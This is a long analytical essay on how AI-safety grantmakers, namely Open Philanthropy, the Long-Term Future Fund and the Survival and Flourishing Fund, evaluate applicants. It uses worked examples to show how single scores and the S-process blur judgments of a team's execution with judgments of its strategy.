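Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave probabilities that reviewers would consider each paper "good", "meh" or "bad". He gave a 10% chance that an academic would call the reflection paper good, a 50% chance that an advisor would call it good as progress on MIRI's agenda, and a 15% chance that an advisor would call it good for reducing AI risk. His figures for "Inductive Coherence" were 20%, 45% and 20%. So he expected the advisors to rate progress and relevance quite differently, although he had said the two were hard to separate.

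Open Philanthropy summarized MIRI's general prediction in stronger terms: reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and this would likely be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, unimpressed reviews are weak evidence about whether MIRI had made substantial progress.

Suppose a donor thinks "Inductive Coherence" is equally likely to be real progress or not. Take Soares's 20% as the chance that an academic calls it good if it is real progress, and assume a 5% chance if it isn't. An unimpressed academic review then lowers the donor's estimate only from 50% to about 46%, but a favorable one raises it to 80%. The advisors' reviews should count for more. With Soares's 45% as the chance that an advisor sees progress if it is real, and an assumed 10% if it isn't, an unimpressed review lowers the estimate from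 50% to about 38%.

A group that had made no progress could issue the same warning, and donors can't let every organization excuse bad reviews in advance. The warning also has no bearing on specific faults, such as a gap in a proof. Still, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, which included long conversations with MIRI and other researchers.

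The reflection paper got the best review, though Soares had expected academics to like it less than any other paper except the delays paper. He had worried that some would dismiss it as an attempt at something Gödel had shown to be impossible, but its reviewer understood it well and admired it. One good review doesn't prove his expectation wrong, and the paper had the advantage of belonging to an established field, theorem proving, with its own conferences. Soares thought the delays paper had been forced into a field where it didn't quite fit.

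Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to using difficulty as a measure at all. In comments that MIRI partly shared with the funder beforehand and Soares later published, he wrote that progress in AI safety mainly looked like greater conceptual clarity. He thought the techniques that eventually mattered would probably have cores so simple that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that," and he saw hard proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. The academics, however, had to say how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. A reviewer who answered "a day or two" meant it as a criticism, but Yudkowsky might not have taken it that way.

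This disagreement concerns output quality, the part of execution that seemed to depend least on strategy. Everyone could agree on whether a proof was correct, and even that it was easy, but still disagree about whether its easiness was a weakness, because they judged the work by the standards of different disciplines.

### The dispute over which papers to review

Soares had told Beckstead that he thought of "Inductive Coherence" and the delays paper as a single result. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the delays paper gives a way to learn from patterns among them. Soares wrote that neither was particularly compelling alone. MIRI was surprised that the simple methods for doing each didn't combine, and its attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Reviewers who assessed one paper at a time would therefore have had difficulty seeing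 what MIRI valued in the pair.

He had also submitted a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, a question in game theory about how agents can learn to predict one another. He thought it had at least a 40% chance of being rated "good" by academics, a higher chance than any of the papers in the review had. In a later online discussion, he said the funder had left it out because it didn't meet other criteria.

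In the same discussion, Soares attributed much of the problem to a miscommunication. He had meant to warn that these papers contained little evidence about the quality of MIRI's output, and that the advisors would need to talk to MIRI to understand why it valued the papers. The funder's staff thought he was discounting only the academics' reviews. MIRI was then surprised by how much weight the funder gave the advisors' reviews of the same papers in its decision, and the funder had not expected that reaction. Soares also blamed himself for explaining the agenda badly to Dewey until late in the process.

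A critic in that discussion wasn't persuaded. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, given Dewey's hours of study and that both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI. He also couldn't see why MIRI hadn't sent its best papers by academic standards when the quality of its research was in doubt. Soares replied that MIRI had released only ten papers directly related to its agendas in the relevant period, and that the funder's conditions had narrowed the choice further. The selection probably made MIRI's output look weaker than it was, but with only ten papers to choose from, MIRI had limited room to look much stronger.

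The sharpest objection was to the comparison with a graduate student, which Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called "bemusingly unfair", although he somewhat agreed with the review overall. He could imagine some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford producing as much, but he thought the wording suggested a much lower standard. He also saw value in finding a technical way to frame a problem, even when the solution turned out to be easy, and wondered whether the reviewers had mostly counted solutions. Steinhardt replied that several reviewers, himself included, cared a lot about theory-building, and pointed to the academics who had asked whether MIRI's definitions captured the problem they were meant for. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the review had given this significant attention.

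### How two judgments became one grant

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to close much of MIRI's funding gap and hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, with a strong chance of renewal the following year. It attributed the smaller grant to reservations about the research, citing both limited progress and limited relevance. It didn't say how much each concern had reduced the grant, or what it would have given an excellent team with the same agenda.

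Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI at all were judgments about theory of change, but not about the theory of change under review. It thought MIRI might bring more technical people into AI safety and widen the range of approaches they considered. It also thought its own assessment might be wrong. If the research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to provide it. Other reasons concerned execution, such as the possibility that a fairly new research team would improve.

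Some reasons belonged to neither judgment:

- MIRI deserved recognition for describing the alignment problem early and in detail, on which the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed.
- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and the funder thought this warranted a "participation grant".
- The funder expected to ask for much more of their time in future.
- MIRI was ready to use the money immediately.

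The funder also had reservations about MIRI's execution that were unrelated to its theorems. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and it mentioned instances of unprofessional behavior. Beckstead's questions about management and staffing did not lead to a separate published rating, so donors learned little about whether MIRI was well run.

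Open Philanthropy saw a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because it thought that amount would most accurately signal its attitude toward MIRI. It expected to give similar amounts to good academic groups in the field, but warned that this didn't mean it valued MIRI's research as highly as theirs. Another donor could use Open Philanthropy's written reasons, but couldn't infer its opinion of MIRI's researchers from the amount.

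### The larger grant in 2017

Dewey's own estimate in 2017 was that the agenda had about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if the work reached a high level of maturity. He assumed success to isolate the work's relevance. Beckstead had wanted the opposite conditional rating, in which the advisors would set relevance aside and judge only progress.

He counted the unfavorable reviews, and the agenda's lack of strong advocates among AI researchers, as evidence that the agenda was less likely to be relevant. That is reasonable, since he would expect good basic science to attract some outside admirers. But it means that reviews commissioned to measure progress also lowered his estimate of relevance. Two scores that share evidence in this way will be correlated even if no rater is subject to a halo effect.

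In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains the decision largely by one new, very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation as a machine-learning researcher, and impressed at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

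Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of the value of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisors' opinions. But it thought the case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable had become "much more robust". That is a claim about relevance, and the evidence for it was a favorable review of a single piece of work. Open Philanthropy didn't say whether the reviewer had praised the mathematics, its usefulness for safety, or both.

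The earlier arithmetic helps explain this large response. If outsiders rarely admire MIRI's work whatever its merit, finding one who does is more informative than finding another who doesn't. The argument weakens if a funder keeps looking until it finds an admirer, because almost any research program will eventually impress someone. The new review did support part of what Soares had said about the 2016 papers, since two of the results that reviewers found unimpressive had led to one that impressed an outstanding researcher.

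The new amount also depended on a budget rule. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and it was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organization's money, to keep grantees independent and not too reliant on one source.

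In 2019, Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million over two years and wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. It gave $7.7 million more in 2020, which brought its general support for MIRI since 2016 to about $14.6 million. Its grants grew much faster than its published opinion of the research improved.

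## The Long-Term Future Fund's single score

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, summed up its opinion of each application in one number. It received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263 of them. With that many applications, and with most of its managers holding other jobs, it couldn't give any applicant the roughly 100 hours that Daniel Dewey spent on MIRI's research agenda.

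The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, from August 2023, sets out the procedure:

1. The fund assigned the application to one manager, the principal investigator, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost.
2. The principal investigator scored it from −5 to +5.
3. Other managers could add their own scores.
4. The fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold.

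The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023, when donations were unusually low and applications unusually good. An application that averaged 2.6 would have succeeded in July and failed in August, even with the same judgments of the team and the plan. The fund does not seem to have published a later figure.

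In August 2026 the fund's managers announced that they were closing it. EA Funds, which ran it, has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds gave no scoring rule or threshold in the launch announcement, but it promised quarterly reports with some explanations of individual grants, starting before the end of 2026. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which launched in December 2023 and still makes grants, describes itself in *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* as a spin-off from the Long-Term Future Fund. *Our grantmaking process* describes the same steps and scale as the older fund's, with a threshold "likely" between 2.5 and 3.

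### What the average hides

Suppose three managers score three invented applications using the formula in the first section. Each plan is worth 5 if its premise holds.

| Application | Probability of premise | Execution | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.6, 2.0, 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Y | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Z | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 3.6, 2.0, 0.4 | 2.0 |

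All three applications score below the threshold of 2.9. The managers agree that X has a good team but disagree about its strategy, while they all like Y's plan and consider its team mediocre.

Publishing every manager's score would distinguish X from Y, because Y's scores are identical and X's are far apart. But only a separate score for execution or a conditional rating could separate X from Z, where the managers agree about the plan and disagree about the team. In a conditional rating, the managers would assume the premise was true. They would then all give X a 4, but they would give Z 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5.

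Real scores are harder to interpret than these. The fund said its managers generally tried to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, not to estimate its cost-effectiveness, and that they scored less precisely when the answer was obvious. X's skeptic could have entered −2 instead of 0.4, since both meant "no", and the average would have dropped to 1.2.

The fund also said its managers judge grants by their own "subjective worldviews", which is the opposite of a conditional rating. For example, it said that if it had only $100,000 to spend over six months, some managers and advisers would oppose any biosecurity grant. Readers could infer nothing about a biosecurity applicant's competence from a low score by one of them.

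To show donors what extra money would buy, the fund ranked six months of applications by average score and blended some of them into fictional examples. One of the weaker examples is an $85,000 grant to a computer science graduate who had already received money to learn about AI safety "without substantial results". A slightly weaker one is $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the fund managers didn't think was particularly impactful. The first description suggests doubts about execution and the second about relevance, but the fund's single score doesn't distinguish between them.

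### How the written rationales separate them

Managers separated the two judgments more clearly when they wrote about them. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) chose the 23 grants in its April round through independent votes and discussion, then published reasons for each. In general, whoever was most excited about a grant wrote the explanation, so readers mostly saw the case for it. Matt Wage wrote about the grant to Ought, a nonprofit that tried out alignment ideas in practical applications, and Oliver Habryka wrote about the grants to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

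| Grant | About the team | About the approach | About neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought, $50,000 | It is strong | It is interesting and worth trying | Ought relies on two funders and should have more |
| MIRI, $50,000 | Its operations staff are the most competent Habryka has dealt with | A basic theory of intelligent agents is plausibly necessary for safe AI | MIRI already has solid funding |
| CFAR, $150,000 | The founders have left, and it struggles to attract top talent | Its introductory workshops have spread good habits of reasoning | Without a grant it might have to lay off staff |

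The amounts don't follow the opinions of the teams. Habryka called MIRI one of the most competent teams working on the long-term future, but recommended only a third as much for it as for CFAR, whose future quality he doubted. CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute, so it needed the money more. (Habryka disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee.)

Some of his sentences combine the two judgments. He noted that MIRI's staff had worked on alignment when it brought them little money or status, and took this as a sign of integrity. He therefore expected MIRI to be right fairly often even when he couldn't see why it was doing something. He was deliberately using his opinion of the team as evidence about the strategy, and he gave his reason, so this isn't simply a halo effect. But a donor who distrusted MIRI's staff would have to discount his view of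 the strategy too.

The clearest separation of execution from theory of change is in a grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student. He asked for $30,000 to continue his work on impact measures, which are ways to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka admired Turner for reading and reviewing mathematics textbooks in public, starting on open problems before he had finished studying, and seeking criticism early. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems of alignment. He said the grant endorsed only Turner's "higher-level process" and not his research direction.

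So Habryka publicly rated Turner's execution highly despite being skeptical of the research direction. But he wrote that he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one that large, if other alignment researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about impact measures. He judged the execution himself and relied on them to judge the relevance, much as a donor might combine a skeptic's conditional rating with a believer's view of the premise.

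He was equally explicit about a $28,000 grant to give medalists at mathematics competitions copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific reasoning. He asked how the book affected its readers, whether young mathematicians were good people to give it to, and whether the team could carry out the plan. The first two questions concern the theory of change. The third concerns execution, which he called the weakest link because he knew little about the team.

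Rationales like these became rarer as applications increased. The Long-Term Future Fund stopped requiring detailed reports after reporting on its 2021 grants, although it still published some. In November 2024 the fund described fictionalized applications at or just below its threshold. The last description ends with the applicant's publications on the reliability of AI systems, experience testing language models, and contributions to methods for evaluating them. All of this concerns the applicant's track record, but the fund had changed the names, so outsiders can't compare its opinion with the work itself.

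### Separate criteria, one number

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists theory of change and track record separately, but it asks each manager for one score and doesn't publish weights. It says it will sometimes fund a project whose theory of change is vague or indirect, and it welcomes applicants with no experience in AI safety if they show other signs of ability. So an applicant can be weak on either factor and still succeed, but nobody can tell from the score which strength made up for which weakness.

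The fund also considers several factors that don't judge the team or the plan, including how much good extra money would do and what the fund would learn from making the grant. It cites its early support for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, when other funders doubted that such videos were worthwhile. The fund made that grant partly to find out whether they were. A manager who expected the videos to fail could still have scored the application well.

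The fund also watches for projects that might do harm, for instance by speeding up AI progress, and this makes low scores even harder to interpret. If a manager thinks a plan would be worth −5 when carried out perfectly, a team with an execution quality of 0.8 gets −4 and a team with 0.2 gets −1. The more competent team gets the lower score because it would do more damage. Someone who took these scores as a measure of competence would rank the two teams in the wrong order.

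Managers also don't score independently. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the other managers read the principal investigator's assessment before they give their own scores. If that assessment describes the staff as disorganized, the later scores may agree because all the managers read that description. This is a sensible way to share information, but it means their agreement is weak evidence that people with different worldviews would reach the same opinion of a team.

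### Whose judgment the score recorded

The average score often reflected the judgment of only one or two people. When the Long-Term Future Fund's chair stepped down in 2023, she wrote that by default only one manager looked at most applications, and the chair then gave them a second look. Managers generally worked between three and ten hours a week on the fund. She felt that the work had gone from lively debate to solitary work as the number of grants grew.

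In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund when it closed, defended its reliance on part-time managers. The fund wanted people who spent most of their time running organizations, doing research or working on policy. In his view, full-time grantmakers have too little contact with that work to develop deep opinions about it. Using part-time managers probably improves judgments of execution, since someone who has run a research group can recognize a badly run one. It also means the judges have careers invested in particular strategies.

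Another former manager became skeptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Grantmakers who know applicants personally have information about management that outsiders can't get, but they also have reasons to be generous. Habryka disclosed in 2019 that he lived in the same house as one of the people he recommended.

Parikh didn't want to pass the fund's name to a new team because he thought its track record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement". Giving What We Can evaluated the old fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it, but its page for donors, *Effective Altruism Funds*, doesn't extend that conclusion to the replacement, which has new managers and a slightly different remit. If the scores depended that much on who gave them, a 2.5 from the old team wouldn't mean the same as a 2.5 from a new one. One manager warned that scores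 weren't directly comparable over time even within the old fund.

### What rejected applicants learned

In March 2024 the fund rejected CAIP, the advocacy group whose director Nottingham quoted, with a standard letter that gave no reasons and said the fund had too many applications to offer feedback. The director then asked several managers individually. By his account, one of them, who had worked at CAIP until that February, thought political advocacy was unpromising in general and that CAIP wasn't getting the results he wanted. Another worried that CAIP was blurring the risk of human extinction with ordinary problems of unreliable AI, and that it would give up honesty for influence. A third didn't know enough about CAIP to have a strong opinion.

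The first manager's answer contains both judgments, and the director couldn't tell which objection mattered more.

The director learned more from Open Philanthropy's rejection letter. The funder thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", and considered its lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. It added that money for lobbying groups was scarce, partly because of their tax treatment. The director objected that the letter had no scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell how far short CAIP had fallen. That is a fair complaint, but the letter indicated that the funder doubted CAIP's ability to lobby more than it doubted the value of lobbying.

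He wanted funders to adopt written rubrics that award points for each criterion, like those he had used when he ran grant competitions for homelessness services. One rubric gave a housing program up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance, which everyone involved agreed was worth having. AI safety grantmakers disagree about how many points a lobbying campaign deserves, and they would have to settle that before using such a rubric. They could still score the plan and the team separately without agreeing on how to combine the two scores.

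Grantmakers gave the director several reasons for avoiding formal criteria. One worried that groups would game them, such as by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff if funders counted meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately included people with different principles. These are reasonable objections to a fixed rubric, but they don't explain why a funder couldn't tell an applicant that it liked the team and doubted the plan.

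Lack of time is a better explanation. The fund turned down roughly 600 applications in the year to March 2023. Ten minutes of feedback on each would have taken about 100 hours, or ten weeks of work for a manager who spent ten hours a week on the fund. The departing chair also defended the decision to stop requiring public reports, because she thought the fund did more good by making grants than by explaining them.

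Writing detailed explanations can also be unpleasant for fund managers. Habryka wrote 14 of the rationales in the 2019 report and then had to defend them against commenters, some of whom were rude. Other readers warned that this would discourage managers from being so open again. The risk is probably greater for judgments of execution, since applicants are more likely to take offense at criticism of their staff than at disagreement over strategy. Funders who give reasons may therefore blame the plan when they actually doubt the people.

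## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's separate recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn on grants, doesn't require its evaluators, called recommenders, to agree. An organization can get a large grant because one of them is enthusiastic. By contrast, when the Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, one manager's doubts could lead to the rejection of an application that another manager admired. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), twelve recommenders took part in the 2024 round, which ended with about $19 million in recommendations. The 2025 round ended with about $34 million.

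### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits Andrew Critch, Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund's Oliver Habryka with developing it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, says the core process has stayed the same since he first served as a recommender in 2021, apart from a new preliminary evaluation. He published a long account of that first round. From his account and the fund's own descriptions, the steps are roughly these:

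1. Each recommender gives the applications marginal utility functions, which are curves showing how valuable one more dollar would be, given how much an organization already has. In 2021 recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount at which extra money becomes useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves. The software highlights disagreements that may be worth discussing.
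3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, stating how much he wants to defer to each one.
4. A simulation hands out the money in small amounts ($1,000 at a time in 2021). At each step it picks a recommender using Tallinn's curves, and gives the next amount to the organization that this recommender values most at the margin. That organization now needs money a little less, so its value drops on everyone's curves.
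5. Tallinn can adjust the results before deciding on his grants.

The simulation compares each recommender's numbers only with that recommender's other numbers, so doubling all of them wouldn't change the grants that person directs. Recommenders therefore don't need a shared scale, unlike managers whose fund averages their scores.

### An example with two recommenders

Suppose recommenders P and Q have $600,000 to give to three organizations, and the funder trusts them equally, so they take turns. To keep the example short, they give $100,000 per turn. The table shows how much each recommender values the first $100,000 an organization receives, then the second, and so on.

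| Organization | Recommender P | Recommender Q |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0 |
| Policy group | 0 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 |
| Training program | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 7, 5, 3, 1 |

P spends two turns on the lab while Q spends two on the policy group. On P's third turn, another $100,000 for the lab is worth 6 and the first $100,000 for the training program is worth 7, so P funds the training program. More money for the program is now worth only 5 to either of them, so Q spends the last turn on the policy group, where another $100,000 is worth 6. The lab ends up with $200,000, the policy group with $300,000 and the training program with $100,000.

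If the simulation had used the average of P's and Q's curves, each organization would have received $200,000. The S-process instead gave half the money to a group that P considered worthless, and the least to the only organization they both liked. A published list of grants would show that Q gave nothing to the training program, although Q and P valued it equally.

Like a low overall rating, P's zero for the policy group could reflect doubts about its plan or its team. The process lets people with opposed worldviews share a budget, but it doesn't show whether they disagree about plans or teams. Tallinn may learn more from the recommenders' notes and discussions, but outsiders mostly see dollar amounts. For example, SFF's 2024 list includes a $288,000 recommendation for CAIP, which the Long-Term Future Fund rejected in March of that year, but gives no reasons.

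Splitting the money is reasonable when recommenders disagree about strategy. Nobody can soon prove whether governments will listen, so a funder may want to support both views. Splitting makes less sense when they disagree about competence, because the most enthusiastic recommender may have missed something. In the earlier example, application Z's team got execution ratings from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the S-process, the manager who gave it 0.9 could fund it alone, even if the one who gave it 0.1 had worked with the team and knew it was chaotic. Discussion might prevent this, but only if the skeptic persuades the enthusiast.

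In 2021, Mowshowitz criticized the process for taking little account of whether a skeptic thought a project was weak or harmful, since neither opinion stopped someone else from funding it. He suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers that their colleagues could see.

### Tracks, the average and the asterisks

In 2024 the fund divided its recommenders into a six-member Main Track and two specialized tracks of three members each. The Fairness Track is for work that spreads AI's benefits and power more evenly, and the Freedom Track is for work that protects people and institutions from concentrated authority. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that values championed mainly by the political left or right are hard to represent through consensus. The fund therefore wanted each value's proponents to have reviewers who "specifically espouse that value".

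For its Fairness Track, the fund recruits people who already believe that fairness matters. In a conditional rating, a skeptic would suppose that it did and then judge the applicants. Recruiting believers avoids the problem of raters who can't assume a premise they reject, but it doesn't show whether a skeptic would rate the same staff equally well. The tracks also sort people more by what they value than by what they expect from AI, so two Fairness Track recommenders could disagree completely about how soon powerful systems will arrive.

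The fund also added a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant whose curves average everyone's. In 2024, the synthetic mean recommended $1.69 million, and three organizations, including The Future Society, received recommendations only from it. In the two-person example, the training program received twice as much under the averaged curves as under turn-taking, so the synthetic mean may help organizations that many recommenders like but few rank first.

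Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, which the fund marks with an asterisk for each objector. In 2024 only the Charter Cities Institute had asterisks, two beside a $119,000 recommendation that came entirely from the Freedom Track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) has two asterisks beside Ovelle Bio and one beside Zig Zag Technology. Over the two years, three of roughly 170 entries were marked.

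The asterisks come without reasons, so they don't separate the two judgments either. In 2021 Mowshowitz talked to the Charter Cities Institute, which helps set up cities with their own rules. He wanted cities that would allow things like medical trials in which volunteers are deliberately infected. The staff told him that this wasn't their aim. He praised their honesty but concluded that they weren't doing the part he cared about. An asterisk from someone with that opinion would look the same as one from someone who thought the staff incompetent.

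Objections may also be more common than asterisks. The 2021 recommenders originally had the right to keep a grant off the public list, but not to stop the grant itself. They unanimously gave up that right because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to approve of the grant.

### How much the tracks' choices overlapped

If people with different values backed the same organizations, that would be some sign that good teams impress everyone. As a rough check based on the published lists, the table below shows how much of each specialized track's money went to organizations that the Main Track also recommended. On that measure, even a token grant from the Main Track would count as full agreement, so the last column counts each organization's money only up to the amount the Main Track recommended for it.

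| Year and track | Track's total | Recommended to organizations the Main Track also chose | Share | Share, capped at the Main Track's amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Fairness | $2.26 million | $0.15 million | 7% | 5% |
| 2024 Freedom | $3.29 million | $1.46 million | 45% | 18% |
| 2025 Fairness | $1.80 million | $0.57 million | 32% | 24% |
| 2025 Freedom | $13.99 million | $11.39 million | 81% | 32% |

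The fund expected to announce its 2026 Main Round recommendations in September 2026, but no comparable figures appear to be public yet.

The 7% probably mostly reflects who was eligible, not a difference in what fairness advocates and the Main Track wanted. In 2024, an application was guaranteed consideration by all three tracks only if it had received a speculation grant, an early payment made before the round is complete. About $1.87 million of the Fairness Track's $2.26 million went to organizations with no speculation grant listed, including Brown University's AI governance lab and a Berkeley professor's research, so the Main Track may never have evaluated them.

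That leaves six organizations, for which the Fairness Track recommended $385,000. The Main Track also recommended five of them, which account for $152,000 of that amount, or 39%. Applying the same restriction to 2025 removes only one small Fairness recommendation and leaves an overlap of 31%, so the apparent jump from 7% to 32% disappears. But the 2024 figure is fragile because $109,000 of the $152,000 went to one organization, the Oxford China Policy Lab.

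The Freedom Track's figures have a different problem, which is that its recommenders didn't always keep to its theme. The fund said that its 2025 recommenders "crossed track boundaries substantially", which made the distinction between tracks less meaningful. The Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, against a planned $2–4 million. Applications aimed at freedom, including those aimed at both values, received only $11.82 million from all recommenders together, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom Track's money went to applications that didn't target freedom. Recommenders who ignore their track's theme will choose more of the same organizations as everyone else.

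### Why low overlap isn't proof of a disagreement about strategy

Even when every track considered an organization, a track may give it a zero for reasons unrelated to strategy or staff. A track with about $2 million may spend it all on its favorites before reaching an organization that both tracks like. The fund's 2026 instructions also ask Freedom and Fairness recommenders to review all applications but focus on those flagged for their own track, so some zeros may come from recommenders who barely looked at the application.

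The method can hide agreement, as it did with the training program. When several recommenders like an organization, once one of them funds it, the others have less reason to. Mowshowitz wrote in 2021 that several people often wanted to give similar amounts to the same organization, and that whoever ranked it highest paid for it while the others could spend their money elsewhere. The lists also leave out applicants that nobody chose, so if all three tracks rejected the same applications, the table wouldn't show that agreement.

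Conflicts of interest can also make recommendations hard to interpret. In 2025 the Freedom Track recommended $1.56 million for MIRI and the Main Track only $46,000, but this doesn't necessarily mean the Main Track doubted MIRI's strategy. Nate Soares, MIRI's longtime leader, was one of the six people on the Main Track. In 2021 recommenders couldn't fund an organization if they had a conflict of interest, and if that rule still applied, Soares had to leave the decision on MIRI to the other five.

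The comparison also covers more than AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million went to AI. The rest went to biosecurity and other causes, including fertility and longevity. A recommender who chose to fund an AI lab over a longevity group may have had no opinion about the quality of the longevity group's staff.

A recommender's earlier comments plausibly explain one zero. The Fairness Track's largest recommendation in 2024 was $419,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, and the other two tracks recommended nothing for it. Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track that year, had in 2021 called the same project, then based at the Foresight Institute, the only funded organization he considered actively harmful. He thought some of its research was worthwhile but strongly opposed its political agenda. He was objecting to the project's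 aims, though nobody has published what he or his colleagues thought of the institute in 2024.

### What a recommender looked for in 2021

Mowshowitz's account of his first round shows the opinions behind the curves more clearly. Six recommenders allocated $9.6 million. He listed ten things that would help an organization get money, describing what worked rather than what he wanted applicants to do. Two of them were separate thresholds. An applicant had to appear competent and able to execute its plans, and it had to appear aligned with the right cause, meaning that it would stick to that cause.

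The second threshold is weaker than a judgment about theory of change. A recommender could believe that a group was sincere about AI safety and still doubt that its papers would make anyone safer. Mowshowitz felt this way about several groups that modeled AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly although everyone would do better by cooperating. He didn't expect meaningful results from them. His list covered impact in a separate item, which told applicants to have a "legible impact story", one that recommenders could easily recognize as useful.

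These judgments worked mainly as filters. The fund had more money than good applications that year, and each recommender acting alone would have returned a substantial part of it. Once an organization was clearly better than nothing, its exact quality mattered less than how much money it could plausibly use. A group that asked for little could receive too little even if everyone admired it, because the default curve fell steadily to zero at the largest useful amount. Mowshowitz regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, and attributed this to the default curves and the institute's modest request.

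Mowshowitz also supported funding Topos although he didn't share its strategy. He thought its researchers had strong mathematical ability and were working on problems that might matter. He would have chosen a different focus in many details, and they didn't share his view of the dangers of advanced AI, but he wanted them to follow their own judgment. With three projects meant to improve scientific research, his doubts were about execution instead. He thought all three were good ideas if the teams could carry them out, but he was confident in only one team's ability to do so.

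In other cases, judgments of the team and the plan were harder to separate. He initially thought that Ought, the nonprofit in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 report, might do net harm by making shallow research easier. Much of his colleagues' enthusiasm seemed to come from knowing the people there and trusting them to avoid harmful projects. As with Habryka's view of MIRI, an opinion about the team took the place of an opinion about the plan.

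Recommenders could also agree that an applicant had made a mistake but disagree about what it meant. ALLFED, a group that prepares ways to feed people after a nuclear war or similar disaster, had estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war. A critic pointed out that ALLFED should have lowered its estimate as years passed without one. Some recommenders took the error as a sign of poor honesty or rigor. Mowshowitz agreed that the calculation was wrong but penalized ALLFED only moderately, partly because he thought funders pushed applicants to produce impressive numbers. ALLFED disputed the criticism, then revised its estimate after several hours of phone calls with him, and he had no remaining doubts about its good faith. The recommenders would still have disagreed about the error if they had scored execution separately.

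### Time and legibility

Mowshowitz thought the 2021 recommenders relied heavily on impressions they already had. They investigated only some of the organizations, usually with one person spending a few hours on each. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after very little research. A vague remark that a group might be incompetent could seriously hurt its chances, and groups that knew the recommenders, or people they trusted, had an advantage.

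Looking for visible signs of competence also favored small, conventional projects. A group that completed several of these could show that it was able to execute, while a group that attempted a few ambitious projects and failed had little to show, even if the attempts were worth making. A recommender using this evidence would rate the second group lower on execution partly because it had chosen a riskier plan. This differs from a halo effect because the recommender might have liked the risky plan and still lacked evidence that the team was good.

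Recommenders are still short of time. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he exceeded the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still had to rely substantially on heuristics. The 2026 round had over 200 applications, and the fund expected about 30 hours from each recommender, or about nine minutes per application if divided evenly. Mowshowitz also complains that the value of a marginal dollar had to reflect many conflicting considerations, and says he didn't know how to avoid this. Rating the team and the plan separately would reduce this problem but take recommenders more time.

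Habryka launched the platform *Lightcone Commons* in July 2026 to offer the S-process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year, with about $20 million expected in its first round. Its evaluators can ignore applications outside their areas, and Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, plans to do so by default. This should give evaluators more time for the teams they examine, but it will make zeros even harder to interpret.

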